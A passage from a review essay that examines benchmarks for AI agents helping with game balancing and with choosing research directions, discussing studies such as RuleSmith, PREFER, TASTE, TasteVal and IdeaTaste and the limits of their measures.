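3. The system scores the rules by how uneven the results are.
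4. The optimiser updates its estimates of how untried rules would score, and proposes the set with the largest expected improvement. More promising proposals get more games.

The score in step 3 is a loss, so lower is better:

loss = |Empire win rate − 0.5| + |Nomad win rate − 0.5| + 0.5 × draw rate

A 60–40 split with no draws has a loss of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

The Empire won every game under the researchers' initial numbers. After 100 proposals, the optimiser had tripled the Nomads' damage, cut the soldiers' health from 13 to 9 and raised the price of cavalry from 3 to 8. The Empire then won 47.6% of 500 new games (95% confidence interval: 43.3% to 52.0%). Three further runs of the optimiser produced rules under which the Empire won 49.3% to 52.7% of 300 new games.

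Testing on new games is important because some rules look balanced only by luck. When the researchers changed how the optimiser chose its proposals, one run reached a perfect score in its own games, but the Empire won 57.7% of 300 new ones.

The loss doesn't reward variety. *RuleSmith* includes a proof that a game without draws can reach a perfect score if its two sides are interchangeable. Randall's civilisations, which played identically by turn 40, might have scored well too. CivMini's sides stayed different partly because the researchers didn't let the optimiser change the cavalry's speed or the starting units. Under one set of optimised rules, the researchers found 229 different three-turn openings in 300 games. But they didn't compare this with openings under other rules, and they acknowledge they can't say whether optimising made the game more varied or enjoyable.

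### Do the results carry over to people?

Rules that are balanced for one kind of player may not be for another. When simple scripted players replaced the language models during optimisation, the Empire's units ended up costing 4 instead of 9. In *Fly, Fail, Fix* (2025), a trained program plays a game, and a language model that can also read images adjusts the settings for up to ten rounds or until the program reaches a target score. Small changes to the physics, such as to gravity, often ruined the program's performance even though people could still play the game.

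CivMini's optimised rules carried over fairly well to other language models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro playing both sides, the Empire won between 45% and 53% of games. There is much less evidence from human players. Four of the paper's authors played 60 games against each other, and the Empire won 32. That result is consistent with an even game, but also with one the Empire wins 65% of the time.

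Three of the authors also played 120 games against the language models and won 103. The Empire won 53 of the 120, which the researchers count as further evidence of balance. But the human players played each side equally often, so if they had won every game, each side would have won exactly half, however unfair the rules. Their win rate with each side is more informative. They won 48 of 60 games as the Empire and 55 of 60 as the Nomads. This difference could be chance, but it gives no extra reason to think the game is balanced.

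The models are also weak players, and a game that is even between weak players can become one-sided once somebody finds a strategy they missed. The human players were still learning too, since most of the models' wins came in a person's first games, before that person had paid attention to the scoring rules. The researchers recorded only wins and losses, so 180 games with human players produced no data on whether CivMini is fun.

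### Scoring what a player might feel

*PREFER* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tries to measure experience directly. It adapts 12 dimensions from two questionnaires for human players. Nine are from the Player Experience Inventory, including mastery, curiosity and immersion, and three are from CORGIS, which covers kinds of challenge. A language model plays a card game, and an LLM judge reads a record of what the player saw, the actions available to it and the ones it took. The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 5 and separately rates the game overall out of 10.

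Different players want different things, so Chai and colleagues use five player types that Li, Li and colleagues (*MeepleLM*, 2026) derived from real board-game reviews. An average rating can hide large disagreements between these types. "Narrative Architects", who want a story, gave the adventure game *Talisman* an average of 7.1, while "System Purists", who care about strategy and balance, gave it 3.4.

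MeepleLM is a small model that reads a rulebook and writes a critique as one of these types, without playing the game. Li and colleagues trained it on about 150,000 real reviews and tested it on 207 other games. Its critiques covered 69.8% of the opinions in real reviews, compared with 63.4% for GPT-5.1. In a blind test, ten people preferred its critiques to GPT-5.1's about three times out of four. It was less good at predicting which games people like. Its rank correlation with real ratings was 0.28, meaning it put roughly 64% of pairs of games in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. Ranking two versions of the same game would probably be harder still.

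Chai and colleagues use the types to decide what to change. For each type, they fit a formula that predicts the overall rating from the 12 dimension scores, *x*₁ to *x*₁₂:

predicted rating = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*x*₁₂

Each weight *w* is the predicted change in the rating when that score rises by one point. For the card game Crazy Eights, the "Thrill Seeker" had a weight of −0.72 on cognitive challenge, so making the game one point less mentally demanding should raise the rating by 0.72. A language model writes a rule change aimed at one dimension, and a second model updates the code. The simulated Thrill Seeker then plays the new version. The system accepts the change only if the chosen dimension moves at least 0.25 points in the right direction and the predicted rating rises.

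If attempts at up to three dimensions fail, the system returns a rejected proposal to the model that writes the rules, with its scores and an explanation based on the play record. The model then tries a different rule with the same aim.

In a separate trial of this feedback step, the first new rule for Crazy Eights revealed the hand of a player who had drawn many cards. This didn't make the challenge suit the Thrill Seeker any better, and according to the critique, drawing had weak immediate consequences. The second rule let players draw up to three cards, stopping early if they wished, and made a player who went bust bury their highest-value card. The Thrill Seeker's rating rose to 6, from 2 for the original game. However, players of Crazy Eights normally want to get rid of their cards, so the supposed penalty helps the player who goes bust, and a human thrill seeker might soon notice that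 there is little to lose.

Across 30 games and five player types, the average rating rose from 2.93 for the original games to 3.33. The best competing method reached 3.05. Ratings improved in 39 of the 150 cases, fell in four and stayed the same in 107. More than half of the gain came from the Thrill Seeker, whose average rose by 1.17 points, while the Narrative Architect's rose by only 0.07. On this scale, 3 means "unlikely to replay", so on average the simulated players still didn't want to replay the revised games.

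All the players and judges were language models, and each version's rating came from a single playthrough. In a separate comparison of judges, the models mostly agreed on which games were much better than others, but their ratings of the same playthrough could differ widely. After a 13–0 win at the card game Authors, GLM gave a 7 for smooth progress and Qwen gave a 2, citing the lack of challenge. People answer the original questionnaires by reporting how they felt, whereas these judges have to infer a player's feelings from the moves. In the invented board game, they might mistake a dull hour of stockpiling grain for careful planning. The doubts about simulated users also apply, and a player type written into a prompt doesn't develop new tastes as it plays.

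### Keeping the designer involved

Older game-design tools relied on people's reactions. In interactive evolution, a program generates a set of variations, a person picks favourites, and the program uses those to produce the next set. The person never has to define what they like and can change their mind between sets. *Mixed-initiative content creation*, by Liapis, Smith and Shaker, describes an experiment in which people played and rated 10 generations of 20 race tracks. The ratings showed that the tracks improved, but judging 200 tracks is tiring, and fatigue is the method's main weakness.

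The space shooter Galactic Arms Race avoids this by counting how often players fire each weapon and generating more weapons like the popular ones. Liapis and colleagues warn that it is often unclear what players' behaviour reveals about their preferences. Counting choices could be particularly misleading for balancing. If everyone drives the Ghost X because it wins, a program that used this method would produce more cars like it.

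Designers may also want something other than fairness or popularity. Partlan, Kleinman and colleagues (2021), in *Design-Driven Requirements for Computationally Co-Creative Game AI Design Tools*, asked two experienced designers to imagine an AI tool for designing computer-controlled characters. The designers chose a stealth game in which a swarm of robots hunts the player. They wanted full control over the details, but also wanted the tool to suggest options and ask questions. They judged success by the player's experience, so they wanted the robots to have flaws that players could feel clever for exploiting. One designer considered "the illusion of fairness" far more important than any mechanical test of success.

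Two designers can't represent a whole profession, but their example shows that optimising a win rate could make some games worse. They also suggested a better use for such numbers, which is to check whether a game plays as its designer intended. If robots with a certain sense found the player 90% of the time, for example, the tool could ask the designer whether that was intentional.

The closest existing benchmark is GameOpt, part of Chen and colleagues' August 2026 suite. It gives an agent 17 playable games and six successive requests for each, one of them about balance. Some requests come from records of people developing games with agents, and a language model wrote others to fill gaps. Across 15 models, balance had the lowest average score of the six areas, at 66.1 out of 100, though level design was nearly as low, at 66.4. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 94.0, but scored only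 80.8 on balance.

GameOpt's requests stay the same whatever the agent does. In one card game, the first request sets the final boss's health at about 200 to 300, and the third is a complaint that the boss has too much health. A real designer might well change their mind like this after playing, but an agent that had already made the boss easy to beat would get the same complaint. Grading relies on evidence such as code, logs and screenshots, which can show, for example, that every car has a weakness, but not that players now choose different cars.

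| Test | Designer's intention | Players' experience |
|---|---|---|
| RuleSmith | A formula fixed in advance | Not measured |
| PREFER | Not covered | Language models play and rate as five player types |
| MeepleLM | Not covered | A model trained on real reviews predicts it from the rulebook |
| Race-track evolution | Not covered | People rate the tracks they play |
| GameOpt | Requests in a fixed order | Not measured |

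No published benchmark seems to have an agent rebalance a game over several rounds with a human designer who reacts to each version. In such a benchmark, models could play the games needed to measure win rates. By the usual approximation, it takes about 780 games to reliably tell a 55% win rate from a 50% one, which is too many for people to play in every round. A few human players could tell much sooner that a version is tedious.

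The designer would write down their aims at the start. After each round, they would see the win rates and the players' comments and decide what to ask for next. Each round would need some new players, to show whether beginners understand the game, and some returning ones, because some strategies emerge only with practice. At the end, the designer and a fresh group of players would separately compare three versions without knowing which was which: the original, the agent's final version, and one in which an optimiser had only evened out the win rates. If the players chose the agent's version and the designer didn't, the agent would have made a good game, but not the one the designer wanted.

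## Can an agent's help in setting research directions be measured?

A game designer can play each version of a game before deciding what to ask for next, but a researcher may wait months to see what a chosen direction produces. By then, the early results may have changed what the researcher wants to know.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) observe that agents have automated some kinds of discovery by trying many changes and checking each against a metric. In most research, someone must first choose which question to pursue, and no reliable metric exists until they have made that choice.

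In an invented example, a researcher wants a medical chatbot to make fewer mistakes and plans to train it on more textbooks. An agent can test this plan because the researcher can count the mistakes. The first results show that the chatbot already knows enough medicine and mostly goes wrong when patients forget to mention a symptom. The researcher could keep the goal and look for another way to reduce mistakes. Or they could decide it is more interesting to study how a chatbot should find out what patients haven't mentioned, and the number of mistakes would no longer measure success. An agent that kept trying to reduce mistakes would then be working on a question the researcher had dropped.

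AI companies still seem to leave decisions about research directions to people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment of agents inside four leading labs, which found no evidence that any of the labs relied on agents to set research agendas.

Researchers call the ability to choose research directions well "research taste". Tests of it differ mainly in what they treat as the right answer, which may be experts' ratings, the results of experiments, what a field or a paper's authors did next, or one researcher's taste.

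### Agreeing with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why a defence that does well on benchmarks fails against new attacks. Ten researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their ratings.

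Before these discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for ratings that a researcher felt strongly confident about after a discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

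The benchmark therefore covers fairly clear cases, but a researcher who wants help is probably choosing between proposals that seem about equally good. Recordings of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. Rereading the proposal would settle the first kind of disagreement, and an experiment might settle the second. The third depends on what each researcher cares about, so one label can't be right for both.

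Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with 60% of the labels. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so this result is only narrowly better than chance. None of the other 18 models was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the strongest on general tests of agents. There are too few pairs to rank the models, but the scores show no sign of the rapid progress that models have made on tasks with checkable answers.

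The models did particularly badly when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. The models' explanations relied on how well each proposal answered its question 42% of the time for same-question pairs and 5% for the rest. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

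This resembles first-request overfitting, because the models kept to the opening question when the experts didn't. But Baig and colleagues had told the experts not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. A researcher who asks an agent a question may well want an answer to it, so keeping to the question could be useful in practice.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the experts had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and that the models had few tokens and no web search. The researchers did have only 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with experts' first impressions, improved by a short discussion. To find out whether the proposals would have led to good research, somebody would have to carry them out.

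### Judging by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) scores agents by the results of their experiments. The benchmark has eight problems from AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The agent describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the first agent then decides what to try next. The agent can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the test measures the choice of experiments more than programming skill.

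Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks without AI assistance, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / agent's computing time

where both times are those needed to reach the same score. An agent that needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

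This is good evidence that agents can change course efficiently after seeing results. But the problem and the scoring rule never change. Jaffe and Sherburn say that they measure only the experimental part of research taste, and that they chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. In the chatbot example, an agent would earn credit for abandoning the textbooks and finding a faster way to reduce mistakes, but not for noticing that the researcher should study something else.

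A similar contrast appears in political science. In November 2026, Hall and Myers reported in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Kanke let agents choose the question as well. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single researcher and once as a small team. For each paper, they proposed five cheap experiments, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five. Other agents then attempted every experiment, and three LLM judges assessed the results.

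Of the 415 experiments, the judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Much of the rest was predictable. About 44% of the proposals appeared on lists of follow-up experiments that models had written after seeing only the paper. Of the experiments, 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all put the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in a team.

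The agents were better at generating ideas than at choosing among them. Their top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that ranking worked better than taking the first experiment the agent wrote down. As far as Kanke could measure, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that hadn't done any of the background reading.

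LLM judges decided which experiments were valuable, so these findings depend on their taste too, and two of the three judges were models that had also proposed experiments. The experiments' results weren't a simple standard either. Four agents tested whether a model's own mistakes were more harmful than random ones, and the evidence supported the idea every time. Three correctly predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points, but the fourth predicted at least 8 and was wrong. Counting correct predictions would have penalised that agent for being more ambitious. Half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still provided informative evidence about the hypothesis, which is the kind of result that might lead a researcher to change direction.

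### What researchers did next

A field's later papers can also serve as the standard for judging an agent's proposed research directions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published between January and August 2026.

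To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A part of a human paper counts as matched if any of the five most similar proposals shares it. Rare matches count for more, with each part weighted by

weight = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. If half of them shared a type of contribution with another paper, that part would have a weight of 1. If only one in 16 shared a research plan, the plan would have a weight of 4.

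People don't match each other very often either. In machine learning systems, the 2026 papers scored 13.6% when compared with one another. Zhong and colleagues therefore report the agents' scores as a percentage of the human level. On average, the agents reached about 26% for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They shared the field's problems and motivations far more often than its concrete approaches and plans. Using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap.

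Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents' main weakness is turning a direction into a concrete approach. This may be right, but comparing the agents' proposals with published papers is a little unfair to the agents. Researchers may have tried other approaches before the one they published and changed their question after seeing what worked, while the agents wrote their proposals without running anything. Some of the gap could therefore come from a lack of feedback rather than poor taste. Comparing the agents' proposals with plans that people wrote before starting work would help separate these explanations.

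An older model also unexpectedly outscored a newer one when agents could see one another's proposals. Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored 6.0% for ideas in machine learning systems, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 2.3%. Perhaps the older model's proposals were vaguer and so easier to match.

A proposal that matches nothing could also be a good idea that the field overlooked. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest, which suggests that most of them were weaker, although experts from a field may share its blind spots.

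Trehan and Chopra avoid treating human choices as correct. They took 19 machine-learning papers and, for each one, paired next steps that its authors had recommended with plausible ones from similar papers. In one example, a project has trained agents to search biomedical literature. The next step could be to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as ways to follow citations, or to let human experts approve and redirect the agents' decisions. The authors recommended the tools, but the other option is hard to call a mistake.

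Eight models from 2025 each saw 80 such pairs in both orders. This gives three possible outcomes, shown here with the rates that random choices would produce.

| Outcome | Models' range | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the authors' direction both times | 45.0% to 67.5% | 25% |
| Picks the other direction both times (stable divergence) | 15.0% to 36.2% | 25% |
| Changes its choice with the order (unstable choice) | 12.5% to 28.7% | 50% |

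Higher agreement with authors doesn't necessarily mean better taste. A program that picked whichever option was worded more like the rest of the project would agree with the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models did. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61% of their 95 decisions, so human readers often disagreed with the authors too.

An unstable choice is easier to criticise than a stable one, because advice that depends on which option came first isn't useful. Consistently choosing a different direction from the authors' could be a mistake or a reasonable difference in taste. The models often differed from the authors on the same pairs, and at least four of the eight consistently rejected the authors' direction on 24 of the 80. One recurring preference was for testing an idea at a larger scale or in more settings. A researcher who consulted several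 models for independent opinions might hear that same preference from all of them.

### Learning one researcher's taste

Even a perfect prediction of what a field will do wouldn't determine what a particular researcher should do. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to learn individual taste from ratings. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models rated the same ideas. The team then trained a separate model on each rater's scores and tested whether it could put new pairs of ideas in the right order.

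| Model trained on ratings by | Correct for researcher 1 | Correct for researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Human ratings were clearly more useful than language models' ratings. But for each of the two researchers, a model trained on the other's ratings did nearly as well as one trained on their own, scoring 1.9 points lower for the first researcher and 5.3 lower for the second. Most of what the models learned was therefore taste that the two researchers shared.

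Gu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write ideas that each rater would like. As a sensible precaution against steering, they gave the scoring model a neutral rewrite of every idea, so that persuasive wording alone couldn't raise the reward. The researchers preferred their own model's idea to one from GPT-4.1 (2025) in 19 of 30 comparisons and 17 of 30. Thirty coin tosses would give 19 or more heads about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the method worked for them.

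Rating 2,000 ideas at a minute each also takes more than 33 hours. The ratings record what a researcher liked before any experiments took place. If an early result changed the researcher's mind, the model would keep producing ideas to suit the old preferences until somebody collected new ratings.

A robot-navigation study comes closer to involving a researcher repeatedly. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had agents run experiments on how well a simulated four-legged robot navigates denser obstacles than it trained on. An earlier version of the system tended to keep refining its best result so far. The new version makes agents write down a prediction before every experiment and prevents them from changing it afterwards.

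The system also has a store, called kkanbu, of one researcher's opinions, values and ways of reasoning. Agents consult it when deciding what to read, which experiment to run, what to analyse and which analysis tools to keep, and it replies in the researcher's voice. Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system across 11 lines of research, once with the store and once without it.

The run without the store produced the best trained robot controller. In both runs, agents rejected about three quarters of their own hypotheses and avoided the earlier habit of endless refinement, so the fixed predictions and other structure were enough to prevent it without the store. The store changed which approaches the agents explored. Only agents with the store explored ways of adapting the robot's behaviour at test time, and they carried over lessons that agents without it had to keep rediscovering.

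The researcher's taste did not improve the score. But the score doesn't measure whether the research came closer to what the researcher wanted. The researcher could best judge that by comparing the findings of both runs without knowing which was which. Each version ran only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The store is also a kind of simulated user. It can apply the researcher's past judgments, but unlike a person, it can't be surprised by a result and become interested in something new.

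### How much depends on the first instruction

If an agent picks its own research question, a few words at the start may strongly influence its choice. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes 13 development runs of a system that chooses a question, does the research and writes the paper. Between runs, Fujimura revised the instructions and recorded what the agent considered.

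Given computer science as the field, GPT-6.1 Sol listed 15 possible questions in one run, none of them about a problem in society. In the next version, Fujimura removed the field and added a hint about using open data to study or help solve societal problems. The same model then listed 15 questions, 14 of them about societal problems, and chose to study the monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water. Told that the readers would be future AI research agents, Claude Opus 5.5 listed 19 questions, 16 of them about the behaviour of AI models or the practice of research.

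Fujimura describes these as observations rather than controlled comparisons, because other parts of the instructions, and sometimes the model, changed too. Some of the shifts also just reflect the agent following instructions, since someone who mentions societal problems presumably wants to hear about them.

In another, more worrying run, seven of the 15 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol listed before the hint were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The agent seems to have taken these topics from its instructions, which limited the resources it could use. A person who mentions a small hard drive while asking for research ideas probably doesn't want ideas about storage.

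In these runs the agent picked from its own list, so nobody could tell it that it had misunderstood. A few rounds of feedback might have removed the effect. Researchers could test this by wording the same request in several ways and checking whether the resulting directions become more similar as a person reacts to them.

### Picking a direction and forming one

The table shows what agents do in each study and what information they receive as they go.

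| Study | Agent's task | Standard | Feedback during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Pick one of two proposals | Experts' ratings | None |
| TasteVal | Choose experiments on a set problem | Computing time to reach an expert's score | Experimental results |
| rTaste | Propose and rank five experiments | Results and LLM judges | None before ranking |
| IdeaTaste | Write a proposal | Papers published later | In one version, other agents' proposals |
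| Trehan and Chopra | Pick one of two directions | Authors' choice, for reference only | None |
| TIGER | Write an idea | One researcher's preferences | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Run a series of experiments | Robot's success rate and range of directions | Results, and stored opinions in one run |

An agent's skill at picking between proposals is only loosely related to how well it helps someone form a direction, though an agent without that skill will sometimes recommend a waste of time. Kanke's agents had many worthwhile ideas but ranked them poorly. A researcher who saw all five proposals could still have chosen well, and might have worked out what they wanted by comparing them, as the essay writer did with drafts. An agent that predicted a researcher's choices perfectly could be less helpful if it used its predictions to show only the kinds of project they already liked.

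Responding to results seems to be another separate skill. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE in August, and by October its successor, Opus 5.5, was beating the best experts on TasteVal. The models and subjects were different, but the contrast is large enough that a score on one test is a poor guide to a score on the other. None of these studies has a researcher react to an agent's proposal, see what happens when the agent tries it, and then change the question.

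Adding such a researcher would still leave a problem that essays and websites don't have, because the direction someone chooses determines which results they see. If the chatbot researcher spends a year on textbooks, they won't learn what a year of studying patients' missing symptoms would have shown, so they can't compare the two and switch. Kanke avoids this by running every proposal, including those ranked last, but each experiment took at most 45 minutes on one chip. Doing the same with year-long projects would cost far more than most researchers could spend on a test.
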